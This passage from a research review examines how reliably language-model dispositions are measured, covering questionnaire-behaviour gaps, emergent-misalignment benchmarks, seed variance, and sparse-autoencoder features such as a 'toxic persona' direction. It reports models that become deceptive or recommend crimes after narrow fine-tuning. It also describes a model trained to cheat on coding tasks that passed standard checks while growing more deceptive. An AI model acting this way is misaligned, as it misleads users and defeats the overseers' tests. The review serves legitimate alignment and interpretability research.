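| 3 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Spreading 100 responses over ten wordings gives a more reliable score than collecting 500 responses with a single wording. The gain is smaller if the ten wordings are nearly identical, because their errors will then be similar.

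As with a fixed set of prompts, rerunning the test with the same instruction would hide this error. With 500 responses, the scores from two runs would correlate at about 0.98 if both used the same wording, but only 0.60 if the wording differed. Lin calls the first kind of agreement test-retest reliability and the second parallel-forms reliability.

### A questionnaire with very stable scores

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the best example of a questionnaire that gives consistent scores for language models. Contreras wrote 300 items about the behavior of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, instead of borrowing statements about human personality. Of these, 240 are direct statements that the model rates on a five-point scale, and 60 describe a scenario with four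 possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. This produced five scales of 10 to 29 items each, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Scores on these scales had correlations of at least 0.965 between runs.

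Averaging can produce such stability even when single answers are noisy. Suppose the models' true averages on a scale have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a model's answer to one item varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. One answer from each model then has a reliability of $0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.20$. Averaging over 10 items raises this to 0.71, and over 29 items to 0.88. Also averaging over 15 runs raises these values to 0.97 and 0.99.

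The items in a scale describe the same tendency in different words, so averaging them also reduces the effect of any one item's wording. Contreras measured agreement among the items with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well a scale would correlate with another built from similar items. Alpha was at least 0.93 for all five scales. For a ten-item scale, an alpha of 0.93 implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between two items, so the high alpha again depends on averaging.

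Choosing the items after seeing the answers probably raised alpha as well. Contreras kept only 100 of the 240 direct statements, using rules that favored items fitting clearly into one group. Alpha was almost the same when he recalculated it from the other half of the runs, but those runs used the same items and models.

The scenario items covered the same tendencies as the direct statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The questionnaire scores are averages over many statements, all asked in the same way.

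### Self-reports and behavior

Contreras also tested whether the questionnaire predicts what the models do. He wrote 20 everyday prompts that gave the models a chance to show the five tendencies, and collected five replies to each from every model. Human raters scored 300 of the 2,500 replies, and three judge models scored all of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Questionnaire and human ratings | Human ratings and judge ratings |
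| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Humans and judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' questionnaire answers predicted almost none of that behavior. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it about two standard deviations below average on guardedness, while the human raters placed it slightly above average. Even on verbosity, the best of the five scales, questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies.

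Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. Their reliability was only 0.31 to 0.62, but this would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. After Contreras corrected for unreliability, the correlation for verbosity rose to 0.71, while those for the other four scales stayed between −0.18 and 0.26. With 25 models, the correlations for individual scales are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for responsiveness extends to 0.46. The average over the five scales is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18 before the correction.

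Jung and colleagues found a similar gap with the human questionnaires. They compared each model's sexism score with the language of its reference letters for men and women, its racism score with the neighborhoods it recommended to Black and white users, and its morality score with its advice on everyday dilemmas. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women that emphasized their warmth and generosity.

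The questionnaires still looked valid when Jung and colleagues compared them only with each other. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47 across models, much as psychologists would expect in people. The questionnaires may agree poorly with the tasks because blunt statements about women or Black people trigger the caution that developers train into models, while a request for a reference letter does not. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each trait, so other tasks might agree better.

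These results give researchers who study features a reason to be careful about which score they use. A feature could correlate strongly and repeatably with a questionnaire score and still reflect only how models answer questionnaires.

### Tests for emergent misalignment

Behavioral tests avoid the problem of self-report, but their results also depend on the questions. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful replies to unrelated prompts. Researchers have linked this effect to an SAE feature, so the quality of the behavioral test matters.

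Most studies measure misalignment with a small set of questions from the experiment that first showed the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies that give reasons to doubt this test. Dickson (2025) found that the misalignment rate depends strongly on the response format. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that the rate changed substantially when they rescored the same replies with other judges and cutoffs.

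Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that harmlessness scores also varied by question, from 73 to 99. They found that the plain format of the original questions almost always produced the most misaligned replies.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. For each behavior, they calculated

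$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the share of replies that show the behavior. The denominator is the largest increase that was possible. If deception rises from 60% to 77% of replies, for example, $\Delta$ is $0.17/0.40$, or about 0.43. This makes behaviors with different starting rates easier to compare, but it also enlarges errors. An error of 0.02 in the final rate becomes an error of 0.05 in $\Delta$ when the starting rate is 0.60.

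The usual eight-question test measured the overall size of the change fairly well (its rank correlation with the average $\Delta$ was 0.84). It was much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, the largest difference in any one behavior was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 from resampling the test items for one model.

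Scores on the eight questions predicted deception less well than any other behavior, explaining only 28% of the variance in its $\Delta$. Models fine-tuned on wrong mathematical answers had an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions but an average $\Delta$ of 0.31 for deception. A researcher looking for a deception feature could therefore count these models as unaffected if they relied on the eight questions.

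### How far judges agree

EMERGE uses two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. Domingues and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa across the eight behaviors was 0.80. Two judges that each mark half of the replies as misaligned would get this kappa if they agreed on 90% of replies, since they would agree on 50% by chance.

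Agreement with human labels was lower, at 0.59 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini, and for deception it was only 0.44 and 0.36. These figures aren't quite comparable with the 0.80, which comes from nearly five million ordinary and difficult replies. The human labels came from one person and covered a sample that deliberately included many difficult replies, with only about 22 labeled test items for each behavior. The lower agreement therefore doesn't establish that the judges share errors a human would avoid.

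Despite this moderate agreement with human labels, both judges ranked the eight base models in the same order by average $\Delta$. The two judges' averages for the same model never differed by more than 0.028, while averages across models ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. An imperfect judge can still rank models that differ this much, but it would be much less dependable for close cases such as the two Gemma 3 models, whose averages differed by only 0.001 under the Llama judge.

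As with wording, a judge that is equally strict with every model shifts all the scores without changing their order. Errors that depend on the model are worse because they can change the order. For example, a judge that scores long replies higher would favor models that write more, and adding other judges with the same bias would not correct this.

Contreras found signs of such a preference. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Much of this difference could come from noise in the human verbosity ratings, whose reliability of 0.31 limits their correlation with any other measure to about 0.56. Correcting for this would raise the human correlation to about 0.79.

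His result for responsiveness is harder to explain this way. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings, or about 0.26 after correcting for noise in the human ratings. Controlling for the length and formatting of replies did not eliminate the correlation with the judges' ratings. Perhaps a common standard of what a good assistant does affects both how language models answer questionnaires and how they rate replies. The evidence is weak because the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.04$) in a single test with 25 models.

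Testers can measure a judge's own stability before comparing it with people. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose making small changes to the judge's instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and having it rate the same replies under each version. They then fit a model from educational testing, in which the probability that reply $j$ gets a rating of at least $k$ under version $p$ is

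$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the reply, which is the same under every version. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of at least $k$, and $\alpha_p$ determines how sharply the judge separates replies on either side of that threshold. If a reply has a quality of 1, $\alpha_p$ is 2, and the threshold for a rating of 4 is 0.5, the reply has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

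Choi and colleagues accept a judge if its quality estimates have a reliability above 0.7 and the spread of quality among replies with the same rating varies by less than 10% between versions. Both limits are conventions. A judge can pass these checks and still make the same mistakes every time, so they then compare its ratings with human ratings. They also treat a thoroughly rewritten instruction as a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks.

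### Retraining with a new seed

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can also produce different scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, report an example from a Greek AI company. After weeks of comparing ways to fine-tune models to reason in Greek, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the training data.

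The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Token sampling did not add to this variation, because the models ran at temperature 0. The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, which was more than any effect of data or training method that the two researchers had measured.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points for a test of this size. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the ratio is closer to 2.5. Three runs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points.

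The scores may not follow a normal distribution, since two runs were nearly identical and one was far below them. In the low run, the model left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its logic score fell from about 55 to 36. But the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek after all three runs. Reasoning in Greek resembles a disposition more than accuracy does, so some dispositions may be quite stable across seeds, at least when the training data teach them directly. A side effect such as emergent misalignment could be less stable.

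In a study of features, variation between fine-tuning runs is a source of error if a researcher attributes a behavior to the training data after a single run, or pairs a feature measured in one run with a behavioral score from another. If she measures both in the same fine-tuned model, a difference between that model and one from another run is real, and the feature might explain it.

EMERGE used one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and data set. Domingues and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the test items, and they acknowledge that these intervals leave out variation between training seeds. Only one pair of neighboring models in the ranking has overlapping intervals. Gemma 3 4B (0.210 to 0.223), for example, appears clearly more susceptible than Qwen3 32B (0.192 to 0.202).

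Even modest variation between seeds could change that conclusion. Suppose retraining changes the score for one model and data set with a standard deviation of 0.04. If these errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.011 for a model's average over 13 data sets and about 0.016 for the difference between two models' averages. The gap of 0.020 between Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B could then easily be due to chance, while the gap of 0.070 between Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B would still be convincing. A claim about one model and one data set would be subject to the full error of 0.04, because it involves no averaging.

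Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that emergent misalignment may vary little between runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control how the training step size changes over time. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run fit the training data better and also gave less misaligned replies than the other. The largest gap between such runs shrank steadily as they evaluated more replies, which suggests that much of it came from evaluation noise. But they varied the schedule and not the seed, so their experiment cannot provide the standard deviation that EMERGE lacks.

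## Features that have been linked to dispositions

The best-known study linking an SAE feature to a disposition also examines emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behavior from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched the model's activations for an explanation. They first showed that insecure code isn't the only training data that causes broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one field produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on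 correct answers did not. For instance, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The misalignment score is the share of replies to 44 prompts that a GPT-4o judge rates as clearly malicious. Each version was fine-tuned with three random seeds, so the behavioral result doesn't depend on a single run.

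### Finding the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The SAE has 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active on each token, and was trained on 136 billion tokens. They applied this one SAE to every fine-tuned version of the model.

They chose features in three steps:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on the 44 prompts, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased after fine-tuning. Eight of the versions had trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They ranked the features by their average increase over the nine versions and kept the top 1,000.
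2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features on every token, at a strength of 40% of the typical size of an activation at that layer.
3. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each. For every feature they used the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent, and they kept the ten features with the largest effects.

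The feature with the largest effect ranked only tenth in the first step, which ordered features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning. None of the nine features ranked above it made the final list. A researcher who relied on the change in activation alone would have picked a feature with less influence on the behavior.

To interpret feature 10, Wang and colleagues looked at the text on which it is most active. In web pages, this was mostly quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was often jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They named it the "toxic persona" feature and tested this interpretation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. The feature's peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that describe a rule-breaking character from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other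 kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. This is good evidence for the interpretation because these prompts played no part in choosing the feature.

Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction. For example, one is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters.

### How well the feature separates misaligned models

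The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the fields of advice and code that Wang and colleagues compared. The activation on any one of the 44 prompts was enough to classify the models accurately, without averaging over all of them.

Perfect separation is weaker evidence here than it may seem. The nine models that determined the ranking were misaligned by design, and the same prompts were used to measure both the feature and the misalignment. The two groups also differed greatly in behavior, because the aligned models had misalignment scores of exactly zero. Reliability is high when true differences are this large, so noise in either measure was unlikely to hide them. Predicting which of two misaligned models is more misaligned would be a much harder test.

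In a further check, Wang and colleagues dropped the 44 prompts from the first step and ranked the features by their change in activation on 100 examples from each fine-tuning data set. Out of 2.1 million features, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three leading sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. The search therefore doesn't depend on prompts that reveal the misalignment, although this check used the same fine-tuned models.

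Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of right and wrong answers. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. They suggest using the feature as an early warning. The same result could also be considered a false alarm, since the feature reacted to training data that had not yet produced any misalignment that the test could detect.

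Results from a model trained to cheat on coding tasks support the early-warning interpretation. The model scored 0% on the 44 standard prompts, but the feature was more active than before training, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. The EMERGE results give a reason to expect standard prompts to miss such changes, because scores on the usual eight questions predicted deception poorly.

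The toxic persona feature does not detect everything that the judge marks as misaligned. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data, including harmless data, also gave such replies, but the feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect, because these models' misalignment rose with their incoherence and many of the replies were garbled or only mildly offensive. They may well be right, but then the perfect separation applies to misalignment produced by synthetic bad advice and code, not to every model with a score above zero.

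### What steering with the feature does

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made it give misaligned replies in the style of a cartoon villain. When offered a single wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's life. Subtracting the direction from the activations of misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The effects of all ten features held across several misaligned models.

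Another experiment helps explain why training on wrong advice would activate the feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic persona feature, without any training, and measured the fine-tuning loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers in the training data. Steering lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice could therefore reduce the loss simply by making the feature more active.

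This fits their broader account, in which a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious, while learning to predict web text. Training on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

Wang and colleagues also tested steering on a wider set of prompts covering several kinds of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature. Misalignment in these models therefore probably involves several features, and a total misalignment score does not show which features affect which behavior.

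### Features that correlate with correct answers

The toxic persona study began with a large change in behavior. A single feature is harder to find for something as general as whether an answer is correct. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for one in GPT-2 in *The Confidence Manifold*. They used TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They gave the model a question with one of these answers and recorded its activation at the last token. They then converted the activations into 24,576 features with a public SAE trained on layer 6, and correlated each feature with the label "correct" or "incorrect".

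Testing so many features at the usual 5% level would produce more than a thousand false positives, so the study used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. To pass, a feature needed a $p$-value below about two in a million. Only 307 features passed, or 1.2% of the dictionary, and the largest correlation was 0.238 in absolute value.

A feature can pass this correction with an even weaker correlation. With 1,280 answers, for example, a correlation of 0.13 would be enough, although it accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the labels. Passing shows that the correlation is unlikely to be zero, but the feature may still be a poor measure of correctness.

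Cho and colleagues compare the features with linear probes, which are classifiers that multiply each number in an activation by a learned weight and add the results. Probes learn from labeled examples, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels showing which answers are correct. The best single feature explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, and the probes explained more than 35%.

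Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of layer. The SAE reads layer 6, but GPT-2's best probe reads the last layer. In a separate comparison of layers, a probe had an AUROC of 0.70 halfway through the model and 0.77 at the end. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to about 13% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.238 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64. At the same layer, the probe may therefore explain only about twice as much variance as the best feature, instead of six times as much.

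The probe also has the advantage of using the whole activation, while each correlation uses one feature. A classifier that combined many features might come much closer to the probe's performance. These figures are consistent with Cho and colleagues' conclusion that information about correctness is spread over many features.

Among the features with the strongest correlations, those associated with incorrect answers respond to hedging, expressions of uncertainty and abstract concepts, while those associated with correct answers respond to names, numbers and specific facts. These correlations may partly reflect how the answers in TruthfulQA are worded. The model also only read these answers and did not produce them, so the experiment measures whether its activations distinguish true text from false text. A model could make that distinction well and still tend to give false answers.

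Cho and colleagues provide more evidence on new data for the probes than for the features. They put both answers to each question together in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by remembering the question. But when they trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, close to guessing. Training on several sets together raised the range to between 0.73 and 0.91 for chat models with at least a billion parameters. A feature selected on a single test could also fail when the questions change.

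### "Reasoning" features that track wording

A common way to find features for a behavior is to compare text that shows it with text that doesn't, and pick the features whose activations differ most. But the two sets of text can also differ in wording, so the selected features may respond to the wording rather than the behavior. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this misleads researchers looking for reasoning features. Reasoning is more an ability than a disposition, but researchers commonly use this method to find features for both.

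The study compared written-out solutions to problems with ordinary web text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each feature, it took the highest activation in each 64-token passage and calculated the difference between the two kinds of text in standard deviations. It kept the 100 features with the largest differences in each combination. In the main experiments, the average difference for these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, so they did distinguish the two kinds of text.

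Ma and colleagues then found the words that most activated each selected feature and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. If a feature represents reasoning, adding "wait" or "therefore" to such text should have little effect on it. Between 45% and 90% of the selected features, depending on the combination, became more active.

That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and each feature's result is its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models or a version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of features with a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) ranged from 23% to 66%. Wording alone therefore strongly activates a large minority of the features in most of these combinations, and a majority in some.

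Ma and colleagues ran a tougher test on the features that did not respond to inserted words. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each feature detects from examples of text that activated it. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, and rephrased real reasoning to try to make the feature inactive. The non-reasoning text had to produce more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original examples, and the rephrased reasoning had to produce less than 5% of it. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind.

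None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", even in text that contained no reasoning.

A feature that behaves correctly on most text could still fail this strict test. A feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly might be a useful indicator even if a determined opponent can fool it. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that many features represent reasoning together, or that one feature mixes a wording cue with something deeper. Their results best support the conclusion that a large difference in a feature's activation between two kinds of text doesn't prove what the feature means.

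They offer a reason why SAEs might favor wording. Suppose the activation on reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue that always points in the same direction and has a size of 1. The other varies with the phrasing and the steps of the argument. Its total size is also about 1, but it is spread over 100 orthogonal directions, so each typically receives only about 0.1. In a ReLU SAE, as calculated earlier, a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ reduces each feature activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets any activation smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue's activation falls to 0.7, while only about 0.3% of the other components are large enough to remain above zero.

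The model loses almost everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, although the varying and shared parts were initially equal in size. The calculation assumes that the SAE already has the ideal set of directions and leaves out how it learned them, so it illustrates a possible cause but does not prove that this cause operates in real SAEs. If it does, it could also affect other complex dispositions. For example, deceptive replies can take many forms, and an SAE might preserve only the phrases that deceptive replies in the training text have in common.

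### Personality features

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) controlled for wording more carefully in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, which looked for features of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, along with published SAEs for its layers. For each trait, a language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation but gave opposite reactions. For example, when a project is due by the end of the day, a conscientious person organizes the tasks carefully and an unconscientious one procrastinates.

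Zhang and colleagues counted how many sentences of each kind activated each feature and kept the features whose counts differed widely. They then steered the model with each candidate at several positive and negative strengths while it answered open questions about how it would behave. A feature passed only if the answers changed steadily in the expected direction.

Most candidates probably fail this second test. A panel of three psychologists checked 723 of them and accepted 138, or 19%. The language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge accepted 286, but the psychologists accepted only 103 of these. A study that relied on the model alone would have accepted 183 features that the psychologists rejected.

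One conscientiousness feature was active in 88.4% of the conscientious sentences and 9.6% of the others, and its average activation was almost 14 times as high in the conscientious ones. But steering it barely changed the model's answers. The model answered that it would remain calm and focused in a complex situation whether the feature was strongly suppressed or strongly amplified. The feature appears to respond to conscientiousness in the text the model reads without affecting how conscientiously the model describes its own behavior.

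By contrast, an extraversion feature with a similar difference in activation (93.4% against 25.8%) had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model describe itself as kind and respectful, and amplifying it made the model promise energy and enthusiasm.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase all the sentences and then repeated the counts, to check that the chosen features didn't depend on particular words. The selected conscientiousness feature, which is not the one that failed to steer, was active in 349 of the 500 conscientious sentences and 20 of the 500 others. The openness feature was much weaker. Its corresponding counts were 208 and 113, a difference only slightly above the required minimum of 80. The paraphrases kept the original situations, so this check doesn't test whether the results hold in new ones.

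Some of the personality features were active on conjunctions, commas and periods as well as on words related to the trait. The two sentences in each pair describe the same situation and have similar grammar, so a feature that responded equally to every period could not distinguish them. The activation of these features at a period must therefore depend on something earlier in the sentence, not only on the period itself.

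Zhang and colleagues think these positions reflect a synthesis of the sentence's meaning. This idea has some independent support. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark in which a model's activation at a period contained summary information about the preceding sentence. A list of the tokens on which a feature is most active can therefore make a wording cue look like a concept, or a concept look like punctuation.

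The main test of the five chosen features used TRAIT, a personality questionnaire for language models. In most cases, steering with a feature could either raise or lower the scores, and it hardly increased the number of invalid answers. Earlier questionnaire results suggest caution, because models' self-reports often fail to predict their behavior. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the steered models on social tasks. Amplifying the extraversion feature, for example, improved teamwork and expression but made the model worse at managing details, roughly as psychologists would expect from research on people.

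### How the choice of SAE affects the top feature

A disposition usually belongs to a whole reply, while most SAEs describe single tokens. Researchers must therefore summarize a feature's activation over many tokens, and the choice of summary can decide which feature looks most important. Suppose one feature has an activation of 0.5 on every token of a 200-token reply, and another has an activation of 10 on one token and zero elsewhere. The second feature ranks higher by maximum activation (10 against 0.5), but the first ranks higher by total activation (100 against 10) and by average.

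The studies above combine activations across tokens in different ways to rank features. Wang and colleagues averaged over tokens, while both Ma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues took the highest activation. Cho and colleagues used the last token. A different choice could change some of these rankings even with the same model and SAE.

Der and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE to reconstruct the model's activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token, but keeps properties of the whole turn, such as its topic or tone. They compared this turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary per-token SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B. Both SAEs had 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active at a time, and were trained on the same chats.

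The two SAEs could describe the same reply quite differently. In one example, the model stated that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, which is wrong because 95 contains a 9. The turn-averaged SAE's top features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles and another for confident mathematical errors. The per-token SAE's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none indicated that the answer was wrong. A researcher looking for an overconfidence feature would therefore have found a candidate only with the turn-averaged SAE.

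In a longer example, a 14-turn conversation, the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues traced the nonsense back through the earlier features that had contributed to it. With the turn-averaged SAE, the path led through a feature for jailbreak prompts. The per-token SAE had no feature specifically for such prompts, and its path led through features for chemical names and a data format.

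Der and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the contrast, but they also tested 2,000 turns that neither SAE had seen. Another language model wrote a detailed summary of each turn, covering properties such as content, form and voice. A judge model then compared lists of feature descriptions in pairs and chose the list in each pair that covered the summary better. The turn-averaged SAE won 87.9% of its comparisons.

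The result reversed when the judge had to use the features to pick the right text from ten candidates. The judge succeeded 95.0% of the time with per-token features ranked by their highest activation and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. Per-token features capture rare details, which makes them better for identifying a particular text. Turn-averaged features better describe a text's general character, which is what a researcher wants for most dispositions. Der and colleagues therefore expect turn-averaged features to work better for judging whether a reply shows a certain persona (the character a model adopts).

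Two per-token SAEs with different seeds would also disagree on many features, so a single missing feature, such as the jailbreak feature, might be due to the seed rather than the type of SAE. The results over 2,000 turns are harder to explain by seed differences because they reflect thousands of features. Still, training several SAEs of each type would separate the two explanations more clearly.

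### Steering as causal evidence

A feature can correlate with a behavior because it causes the behavior, because it activates when the model is processing misbehavior in its own reply, or because something else, such as the wording of the prompt, causes both. Steering can rule out some of these explanations. The researcher adds the feature's direction to the model's activations and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged, so a change in the replies must result from that addition.

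The conscientiousness feature correlated strongly with the text, but steering showed that it had almost no influence on the replies. The toxic persona feature is the best supported of the features here because it passed both correlational and steering tests. It was more active in misaligned models, adding it caused misalignment, and subtracting it reduced misalignment.

Steering evidence also has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues steered every token at the greatest strength that left most replies coherent, which may push activations well beyond what the model produces without steering. Their experiment therefore shows that the direction can cause misalignment, but not that the feature's normal activity made the fine-tuned models misbehave. Subtracting the direction tests this more directly, but a fixed subtraction can overshoot and push the model toward the opposite behavior. A better test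 would remove exactly the activation that fine-tuning added.

Strong steering can also damage the model's performance in general. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three supposed reasoning features, at twice their highest observed activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model was probably failing to give usable answers. A drop like this is weak evidence about whether a feature represents reasoning. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting incoherent replies to 10%.

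A third weakness is that a feature may represent something narrower than the disposition it is linked to. Ma and colleagues point out that steering with a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and so change how it approaches a problem, even though the feature represents only the word. Likewise, a direction that makes GPT-4o talk like a villain might represent villainous speech rather than malicious intent. Testing the steered model's actions as well as its answers to open questions would help distinguish the two.

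Causal evidence also has to come from each model separately. Suppose researchers select one sycophancy feature in each of three models, and steering with each feature makes its model flatter users more. They would have three causal results, but they couldn't use cosine similarity to determine whether the three features are the same. They would also learn little from comparing the feature's average activation with flattery across the models. Even if the two were unrelated, ranking the three models by each would give the same order one time in six.

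### What a new seed could change

These studies all link features to behavior using a single SAE for each model and layer. New prompts, paraphrases and fine-tuning runs test other sources of error, but they can't show whether an SAE trained with a different seed would have yielded the same feature.

Once researchers know the direction of the toxic persona feature, they can steer GPT-4o by adding it to the model's activations, without running the SAE. The effect depends on the model and the direction, so it would be the same even if no other SAE found that direction. A causal claim about one direction therefore doesn't need to be replicated with a second SAE seed.

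The claim that this feature is the model's own unit for a toxic persona needs evidence from a second SAE. Another SAE might split the same content between a feature for cruel dialogue and a feature for jailbreak characters, each with a weaker effect. It might also contain a feature with a stronger effect than any of the ten that Wang and colleagues found, since they could search only the directions in their own SAE. Feature stability varies so widely between SAEs that successful steering does not show whether this feature would reappear.

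Even a match by the usual standard would not guarantee the same steering effect. If the closest feature in a second SAE has a cosine of 0.7 with the original, adding 10 units of it moves the activation 7 units in the original direction and about 7 units perpendicular to it. This might produce a similar but weaker change in behavior, or the perpendicular movement might make the replies incoherent before the behavior changes.

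Of the feature's uses, detection is the most sensitive to the seed. Steering needs only the decoder direction, but detection depends on when the feature is active, and therefore on the encoder and on competition with other features. With another seed, the feature might no longer separate misaligned from aligned models perfectly, even if steering worked just as well.

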